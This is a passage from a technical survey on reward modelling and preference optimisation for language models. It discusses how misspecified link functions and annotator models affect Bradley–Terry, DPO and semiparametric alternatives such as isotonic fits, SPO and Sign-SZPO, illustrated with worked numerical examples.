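Mohri and Zhong first prove that a nearly optimal logistic loss can't give a useful guarantee of correct rankings if, for some pairs of answers, every model in the class gives the two answers almost the same score. They argue that this applies to neural networks. Suppose no model in the class can separate two answers' scores by more than 0.01. A model that gives both the same score has a logistic loss of 0.693, and the best possible model has a loss of 0.688. The first model's loss is almost optimal, yet it hasn't learned which answer is better.

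This result requires a limit on how far apart any model can score near-identical answers, whereas the result about unanimous labels assumes that scores can grow freely. The two assumptions cannot both hold for the same model class, so which result applies in practice depends on how much training limits the scores. Misranking two near-copies is usually harmless, except when a small edit, such as dropping a "not", reverses the meaning.

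If every pair of scores differs by at least $\gamma$, a guarantee becomes possible. For DPO's loss, the excess ranking error is then at most the excess loss divided by $\beta\gamma$, after allowing for the limits of the model class. A neural network can't meet this condition strictly, because its scores change continuously and must cross zero wherever its preference reverses. Mohri and Zhong therefore subtract a margin from the gap inside the loss. Their method, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two answers:

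$$-\log\sigma\big(g - \tau D(y_w,y_l)\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance such as one minus the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the learned gap exceeded the target margin on 72.3% of test pairs with SA-DPO, 63.0% with SimPO (which uses a fixed margin), and 58.0% with DPO. The paper also reports a head-to-head win rate of 58.5% for SA-DPO's answers. The win rate is more relevant because SA-DPO trains directly for larger margins.

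A better ranking guarantee does not make the gaps more accurate. For a 75% choice rate, minimizing the logistic loss gives a gap of 1.10 without a margin and 1.78 with a margin of 1. The margin also stretches small gaps proportionally more than large ones. A developer who uses a margin therefore cannot read the fitted gap as log-odds.

Mohri and Zhong also find tighter bounds for losses that grow faster for wrong answers. Suppose a model's scores can differ by at most 2 and the target margin is 3. Even if the model ranks every pair correctly, the bound on its ranking error can't fall below 43% for the logistic loss with $\beta = 1$, compared with 12.5% for a cubic hinge loss. But the cubic loss is a poor choice when labels may be flipped. Under it, a label that contradicts the model by 10 units produces a gradient 121 times as large as one at a gap of zero, compared with twice as large under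 the logistic loss. Losses that level off limit the effect of flipped labels, but Mohri and Zhong note that the bounds for these losses do not improve with larger margins.

### Assuming the wrong judge

A model with the right link can still fail if it assumes the wrong kind of judge. Dumoulin and colleagues call this annotator misspecification and demonstrate it with two simulated coffee drinkers. One likes iced coffee, with a favourite temperature of $-2.5$ on a scale from $-10$ to 10, and the other likes hot coffee, with a favourite of 2.5. Each follows Luce's choice rule, which for pairs is Bradley–Terry. The iced-coffee drinker makes 40% of the comparisons and the hot-coffee drinker makes 60%, but the data don't record who made which.

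The researchers fitted a model that assumed a single judge following the same rule. The trained policy served lukewarm coffee, which neither judge wanted, because a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate. If opponents are spread evenly over the scale, a lukewarm coffee at 1 on the scale beats a random alternative about 78% of the time. The hot drinker's favourite wins 75% of the time and the iced drinker's 69%, because each loses badly with the other judge.

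Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. They trained two language models to use as judges, one on short sentences of up to 20 tokens and the other on long sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Each judge scored a sentence by its average log-probability per token, and the logistic link turned the difference in scores into a choice. The researchers generated 32,768 pairs of sentences with a third model and built two datasets, one in which a randomly chosen judge decided each comparison and another in which a single judge liked both short and long sentences.

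They then trained the third model on each dataset, assuming a single judge each time. On the second dataset, which did come from one judge, the model learned to write both short and long sentences. On the first, which came from two judges, it wrote many medium-length sentences, though neither judge favoured them. A mixture model separated the two coffee drinkers using choices that weren't labelled by drinker, but the number of drinkers had to be specified. The same approach failed on the sentences.

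The choice of utility can do as much damage as the number of judges. When the long-sentence judge scored sentences by total log-probability, it preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time, because every extra token lowers the total. When it scored them by average log-probability per token, it preferred the short ones 5% of the time. The link was logistic in both cases.

Dumoulin and colleagues also show that DPO's result depends on what the judge compares. Suppose a judge follows Luce's rule with $v(y) = p^*(y)$, where $p^*$ is the judge's ideal mix of answers. DPO then converges to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^*(y)^{1/\beta}$, which is generally not $p^*$. DPO recovers $p^*$ only if the judge scores each answer by how much more common it is in the ideal mix than in the reference policy, with $v(y) \propto (p^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^{\beta}$. Real labellers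 seem unlikely to do this, since they don't know how often the reference policy produces an answer.

### When the ranking survives and when the policy changes

A reward model trained with the wrong link often still ranks answers correctly. Suppose that all labellers share one utility, the true link is any strictly increasing curve, the data cover every pair equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. An answer with higher utility then has a higher win rate against any given other answer. The Bradley–Terry fit and IPO's squared loss with free scores both rank answers by their average win rate, so both get the order right.

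A wrong link can change the ranking when some pairs are never compared. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, C beats B 90% and D beats C 90%, and nobody compares A with D. Under the logistic link, A is 4.60 units above B and D is 4.39 above B, so A ranks first. Under the probit, A is 2.33 above B and D is 2.56 above B, so D ranks first. Both links reproduce all three choice rates exactly. A developer could settle the order by asking labellers to compare A with D, or try to estimate the link from the rest of the data.

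Even when the order is right, a wrong link can change the policy, because training with a drift penalty also depends on the sizes of the gaps. Suppose two prompts each have two answers that the reference policy produces equally often. Labellers prefer the better answer 60% of the time on the first prompt and 99% on the second. For each link, the developer sets $\beta$ so that the trained policy gives the better answer 99% of the time on the second prompt. On the first prompt, the policy then gives the better answer 60% of the time with logistic gaps, 62% with probit gaps, 72% with linear gaps and 51% with Cauchy gaps.

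Mistaking a probit judge for a logistic one therefore changes little in this example, once the developer has adjusted $\beta$. The mistake matters more with a Cauchy judge, because the policy moves further on close comparisons than the true utilities justify.

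## Learning the link from the data

A developer who does not know the link can estimate it along with the rewards, assuming only that it is increasing. This can work in principle because comparisons can identify utility gaps up to a common unit even when the link is unknown. In practice, a flexible link needs more data than a fixed one and makes training harder.

### Fitting scores and a curve in turn

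Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between two steps. The first step fits a score for each option under the current link. The initial link is logistic, so the first fit is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The second step keeps those scores and uses isotonic regression to find the increasing curve that best matches the observed choice rates.

Suppose labellers compare each pair of four answers, A, B, C and D, 100 times, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers scores of about 2.0, 1.4, 0.4 and 0, respectively. The table lists the pairs by score gap.

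| Pair | Score gap | Observed rate | Logistic curve | Increasing curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over D | 0.4 | 63% | 60% | 63% |
| A over B | 0.6 | 73% | 65% | 73% |
| B over C | 1.0 | 81% | 73% | 79.7% |
| B over D | 1.4 | 80% | 80% | 79.7% |
| A over C | 1.6 | 78% | 83% | 79.7% |
| A over D | 2.0 | 85% | 88% | 85% |

The last column comes from the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It goes through the observed rates in order and, wherever a rate is lower than the one before it, replaces both with their average. Here 81% and 80% become 80.5%. The next rate, 78%, is lower than that, so the algorithm averages all three and gets 79.7%. The rates no longer fall anywhere, so it stops. Yamasaki joins the fitted points with straight lines and uses the mirror image for negative gaps.

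The logistic curve has a root-mean-square error of 5.5 percentage points against the observed rates, compared with only 0.9 for the increasing curve. The smaller error is suspiciously small, because with 100 judgements per pair even the true choice rates would typically differ from the observed rates by about 4 points. The increasing curve has therefore partly fitted noise.

Refitting the scores under the new curve is harder than the first round. The curve is flat between gaps of 1.0 and 1.6, so the gradient is zero in that range, and the loss is no longer convex. Yamasaki accepts only steps that do not raise the training error, so the fit to the training data cannot get worse, but it may not be the best possible.

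Flat stretches can also produce ties. If C had beaten D only 46 times but done well enough against A and B to keep its higher score, the win rate would be 46% at a gap of 0.4 and, by symmetry, 54% at a gap of $-0.4$. The algorithm would average these to 50%, a tie. Yamasaki therefore ranks options by their average predicted win rate instead of their scores.

Yamasaki simulated matches among 25 to 400 players using a Cauchy link, with 1, 5 or 25 matches per pair, and predicted the win rates of pairs that had not met. Learning the link often gave a lower squared error than the logistic fit, most clearly when data were very scarce or very plentiful. With scarce data, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gave extreme scores, and the learned link made its predictions less extreme. Only the gains with plentiful data seem to come from correcting the link's shape.

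The first version, which fitted a single curve to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, was usually the best. Further rounds tended to overfit, so Yamasaki used cross-validation to choose the number of rounds. On one season each of Premier League football and Major League Baseball, the learned curve improved predictions mainly when the training set was small. On a season of men's tennis with 457 players, it helped across a wider range of training sizes. Rankings improved in most cases, which Yamasaki attributes partly to declaring ties where the order was unclear from the data.

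The main experiments compare the learned curve only with the logistic link, so they do not show whether it beats a probit or a correctly chosen Cauchy link. They use squared error because a learned curve can reach 0% or 100%, and the held-out log-loss becomes infinite if an outcome given 0% occurs even once.

### Bias from the wrong noise

Recovering the underlying scores is a separate test from predicting results. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2026) estimates scores without specifying the noise distribution. The method requires a measured variable that varies continuously over a wide range and shifts the utility gap, and it fixes the variable's effect at one unit of utility per unit of the variable. This variable works like a handicap in sport. The handicap that makes two players evenly matched shows the size of the gap between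 them, whatever the noise distribution. In the paper's analysis of the 2018–19 NBA season, the variable was the difference between the teams' recent win percentages.

They then compared their estimator with maximum likelihood under a logistic link, using about 100 items, one comparison per pair and 1,000 repetitions. The table gives the average error in the score of one item.

| True noise | Logistic maximum likelihood | Noise left unspecified |
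|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.167 | −0.008 |
| Mixture of two normals, variance 1 | 0.216 | 0.006 |
| Logistic, variance 1 | 0.206 | −0.016 |
| Standard logistic, variance 3.3 | 0.012 | −0.070 |

In the third row, the noise is logistic but has a smaller variance than the fitted model assumes, and the bias is about as large as with the mixture. Much of the bias in the first two rows therefore probably comes from assuming too much noise rather than the wrong shape. The model cannot correct this by rescaling, because it fixes both the unit of utility and the amount of noise. In reward modelling, adjusting $\beta$ can offset an error of scale, so a wrongly shaped link would do a developer less harm than these biases suggest.

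When the standard logistic model is right, leaving the noise unspecified makes this item's estimate worse. Its bias is $-0.070$, compared with 0.012 under the logistic model. Song and colleagues expected this because a correct assumption adds information.

### Three ways to train a policy

Most answers from a language model appear in only one comparison, so a developer cannot fit a separate score for each one. Kallus instead applies the idea to the policy. As in DPO, the gap between two answers is how far the policy has shifted the log-odds between them from those of the reference policy. DPO multiplies this gap by $\beta$ and puts it through the logistic function. Kallus replaces the logistic function with an unknown link and drops $\beta$, since the link can absorb any multiplier. Kallus proposes three learners under the name semiparametric preference optimization (SPO).

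Profiled SPO (PSPO) is closest to isotonic Bradley–Terry. It scores each candidate policy by the highest likelihood that any increasing curve could give the recorded choices. In practice, training alternates between fitting the curve with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm and taking some gradient steps with the curve held fixed. Kallus proves that PSPO finds the best policy given unlimited data, but not how quickly it converges as the data grows. A small change in the policy can reorder the gaps and change which rates the algorithm pools, so the loss surface is rough.

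Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO) replaces the increasing curve with a regression. For example, to predict the choice at a gap of 1.2, it averages the outcomes of other comparisons whose implied gaps are close to 1.2, giving the closest ones the most weight. It leaves each comparison out of its own prediction and recalculates the regression as the policy changes.

This recalculation makes errors in the curve matter less. When the policy changes slightly, the implied gaps change, and the new regression absorbs whatever part of the change is common to all pairs with the same gap. The policy then learns only from differences between pairs that share a gap. An error in the curve affects all those pairs alike, so its first-order effect cancels. The remaining effect is second-order, so halving the curve's error cuts its effect on the policy to roughly a quarter.

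OSPO does not require the curve to be increasing, so a policy that favours all the worse answers would produce a decreasing curve and fit the choices equally well. After training, Kallus checks whether the implied gaps correlate positively with the choices and reverses their sign if they do not.

Ranking SPO (RSPO) needs no curve at all. An increasing link preserves the order of the gaps, so a good policy should imply larger gaps in favour of the first answer where labellers picked the first answer than where they picked the second. RSPO therefore compares pairs of answers with other pairs. If $s_i$ is the implied gap between the chosen and the rejected answer in comparison $i$, the practical version minimises

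$$\sum_{i,j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i+s_j)}\big),$$

whereas DPO, with the same gaps, would minimise the sum of $\log(1+e^{-s_i})$ over single comparisons.

RSPO penalises a policy much more for disagreeing with labellers when it implies a large gap between the two answers. For example, a policy might agree with the labeller in one comparison and disagree in another. If it favours the chosen answer by 3 in the first and the rejected answer by 1 in the second, then $s_1 + s_2 = 2$ and this combination adds 0.13 to the loss. If it agrees by 1 and disagrees by 3, the sum is $-2$ and the combination adds 2.13. The order of the gaps across many pairs therefore provides information about their sizes. A batch of 64 comparisons yields 4,096 combinations, so RSPO uses each judgement many times.

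For simple policy classes, Kallus proves that the errors of OSPO and an idealised RSPO both shrink almost in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. For more flexible classes, the guarantees can differ greatly. In one case, OSPO's error bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of comparisons and RSPO's to the twelfth root, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO. These are upper bounds, and actual errors may shrink faster. The RSPO guarantee applies to a step-shaped loss that gradient descent cannot minimise, not to the smooth version above.

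After training with any of the three, the developer still has to choose $\beta$ to meet the drift limit. For a language model, Kallus does this by mixing the trained and reference models' scores for each next token, with weights $1/\beta$ and $1 - 1/\beta$ respectively. The mixture only approximates the intended policy, and is most accurate when the two models are close.

### Kallus's experiments

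To test the learners, Kallus generated choices from a link that moves gradually away from the logistic:

$$F(d) = \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(d-s)\big) + \tfrac12\,\sigma\big(4(d+s)\big).$$

At $s = 0$ this is a logistic link. At $s = 1.5$, a gap of 1 gives a choice rate of 56%, a gap of 1.5 gives 75%, and a gap of 2 gives 94%. Pooled judgements would follow this curve if half the judges favoured the first answer they saw by 1.5 units and the other half favoured the second by the same amount.

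In the synthetic experiment, a small neural network chose among 10 answers to each prompt. Kallus trained it on 1,000 preference pairs, repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times at each setting, and measured the average true reward at a fixed drift limit.

| Learner | Logistic link ($s = 0$) | As $s$ rises to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Good | Deteriorates |
| PSPO | Below OSPO | Roughly flat |
| OSPO | Good | Best throughout |
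| RSPO | Good | Holds up at first, then deteriorates |

RSPO declined because its practical, trainable version uses a logistic loss, which brings back some of the sensitivity that the ideal version avoids by depending only on order. The shape of the link hardly affected PSPO, but it still did less well than OSPO, which is consistent with PSPO's rough loss surface.

This is a severe test of DPO. With $s = 1.5$, if the simulated judges choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, they choose A over C 99.9% of the time. That rate would be 90% under a logistic link and 91% under a probit link. The simulated judges therefore differ from logistic judges far more than probit judges do, so DPO's decline is weak evidence of how it would perform if people followed a probit link.

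Kallus also trained a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model scored them. Kallus treated these scores as the true reward and simulated choices between the answers with the same family of links. Because the true reward is known, the link can be changed on its own, but no person judged the answers.

With a logistic link, the methods performed similarly. As the link moved away from the logistic, DPO's performance deteriorated more than that of the three SPO learners. This time RSPO was the most stable, while PSPO and OSPO gave noisy results. Kallus advises reading the results qualitatively because there were only four repetitions.

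Different learners did better in the two experiments, probably because OSPO's statistical advantage matters less when the model is hard to train. In the Qwen3 experiment, OSPO fitted its regression to a rolling memory of up to 4,096 past comparisons, and the gaps stored there gradually went out of date. Both PSPO and OSPO also needed 5% of the logistic link mixed in, partly because a flat learned curve gives the policy little to learn from.

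A simpler option would be to train an initial policy, estimate the link once from that policy's implied gaps, and then train again with the link fixed. The final stage would resemble DPO with a different link function. Kallus suggests this as future work, but it is unclear whether the initial policy would be accurate enough to give a good estimate of the link.

### Searching for a better policy by majority vote

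If a developer can keep collecting judgements during training, it is possible to improve a policy without estimating rewards or a link. The algorithm in *Sign-SZPO*, which Qining Zhang and Lei Ying first released in 2025 under the name ZSPO, repeats four steps:

1. Add a small random change to all of the policy's parameters.
2. Sample behaviour from the original policy and from the changed one.
3. Ask judges to compare many such samples, and take a majority vote.
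4. Move the parameters in the direction of the random change if the changed policy wins, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

The link does not matter here because the algorithm uses only the winner of the vote. A small change improves the policy if it points at least partly towards higher average reward, so the algorithm can use the vote to choose between two opposite directions. Over many rounds, the steps add up to progress towards higher reward because their sideways parts cancel on average.

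Those sideways parts make the search slow. If the random change has a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter, a policy with a million parameters takes steps of length 1,000 but moves only 0.8 uphill on average. Each vote may also require many comparisons. If two nearly identical policies split the judges 51% to 49%, that lead takes about 10,000 comparisons to reach two standard errors, and the algorithm would need a new vote for the next step.

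A majority vote can also choose the worse policy when a policy's reward varies from run to run. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 5 in 40% of runs and nothing in the rest. The second averages 2, but an accurate judge who sees one run from each prefers the first policy's run 60% of the time. If the judge compares the average of ten runs from each, the second policy wins about 89% of the time. The algorithm therefore lets judges compare batches of runs, but *Sign-SZPO* acknowledges that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

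Zhang and Ying prove that the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would improve, though it may not be the best policy overall. The proof requires the link to be smooth and not flat at zero. The guarantee covers tasks with many steps and chance events, where DPO's formula generally does not apply. In experiments with simulated judges, including some with a linear link, the algorithm compared favourably with methods that assumed Bradley–Terry. The paper presents these experiments as a proof of concept.

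### Keeping only the order

A developer can also try to learn only how answers rank, without learning the sizes of the gaps between them. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-François Ton argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, a property they call order consistency. Bradley–Terry models can have this property, and so can an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether labellers chose or rejected it. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward.

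In the four-answer example, A won 79% of its comparisons, B 63%, C 35% and D 24%. A classifier with enough data would learn these rates and give the answers rewards of 1.31, 0.52, $-0.63$ and $-1.15$. The order is the same as in the Bradley–Terry fit, but the gaps no longer correspond to the log-odds of a head-to-head choice. Under a logistic link, the gap of 2.46 between A and D would mean that A is chosen over D 92% of the time, but the observed rate was 85%.

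The classifier ranks answers correctly under any increasing link if everyone shares one utility and every answer faces similar competition. Uneven competition can reverse the order. If a developer mostly compares good answers with other good answers, each wins about half the time, while a mediocre answer that faces only bad ones may win 90% of the time. The classifier would rank the mediocre answer first. A Bradley–Terry model can avoid this mistake if other comparisons connect the two groups.

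Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 setups, covering six language models, two datasets, and labels that varied in number, accuracy and pairing. The classifiers were competitive with Bradley–Terry models. This suggests that choosing good answers does not require the pairwise formula, but the labels came from existing reward models, so the result is not evidence about how people choose.

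Knowing the order of several answers is enough to pick the best one, but not enough for reinforcement learning. Kallus draws a similar distinction in discussing older methods from economics that allow a different link for every pair, as long as each link gives 50% at a gap of zero. With a flexible reward model, those methods generally recover only which answer in each pair is better. Training on the result would favour a reward that agrees with the true one about every pair, which Kallus considers valuable, but that reward could lead to a different policy.

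### When a flexible link is worth its cost

A learned link can improve on a fixed one only if the data contain enough information about the curve. Telling a logistic judge from a probit one takes thousands of judgements, even on a favourable pair. If either link fits people's choices closely, a flexible curve will mostly add noise. It is more likely to help if judges lapse often or follow a link as unusual as Kallus's shifted one.

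The developer also can no longer read a gap as log-odds and has to look up the choice rate on the fitted curve, which is unreliable for gaps larger than those in the data. In the four-answer example, Yamasaki's curve stays at 85% for every gap above 2, whereas the logistic link gives 99% at a gap of 5. A developer would most want predictions for these larger gaps, because training often pushes a policy towards answers better than any in the dataset.

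Letting the curve take any shape does not help if the correct curve differs between prompts. Suppose the rationality parameter is 3 on half the prompts and 0.5 on the other half. At a utility gap of 2, labellers choose the better answer 99.8% of the time on the first half and 73% on the second. A single learned curve would predict about 86% for all prompts, which is too low for the first half and too high for the second.

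The experiments described in this section used data from simulations, existing reward models and sports results, not people's judgements of chatbot answers. Before retraining a model, a developer could run a test that takes much less compute. They could use an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model to sort held-out human judgements by the predicted gap in reward between the two answers, then fit one increasing curve to the choices. A curve close to the logistic would suggest that a learned link would help little. A clear departure would be harder to interpret, because overconfident rewards, lapses and disagreement between labellers can all bend the curve.
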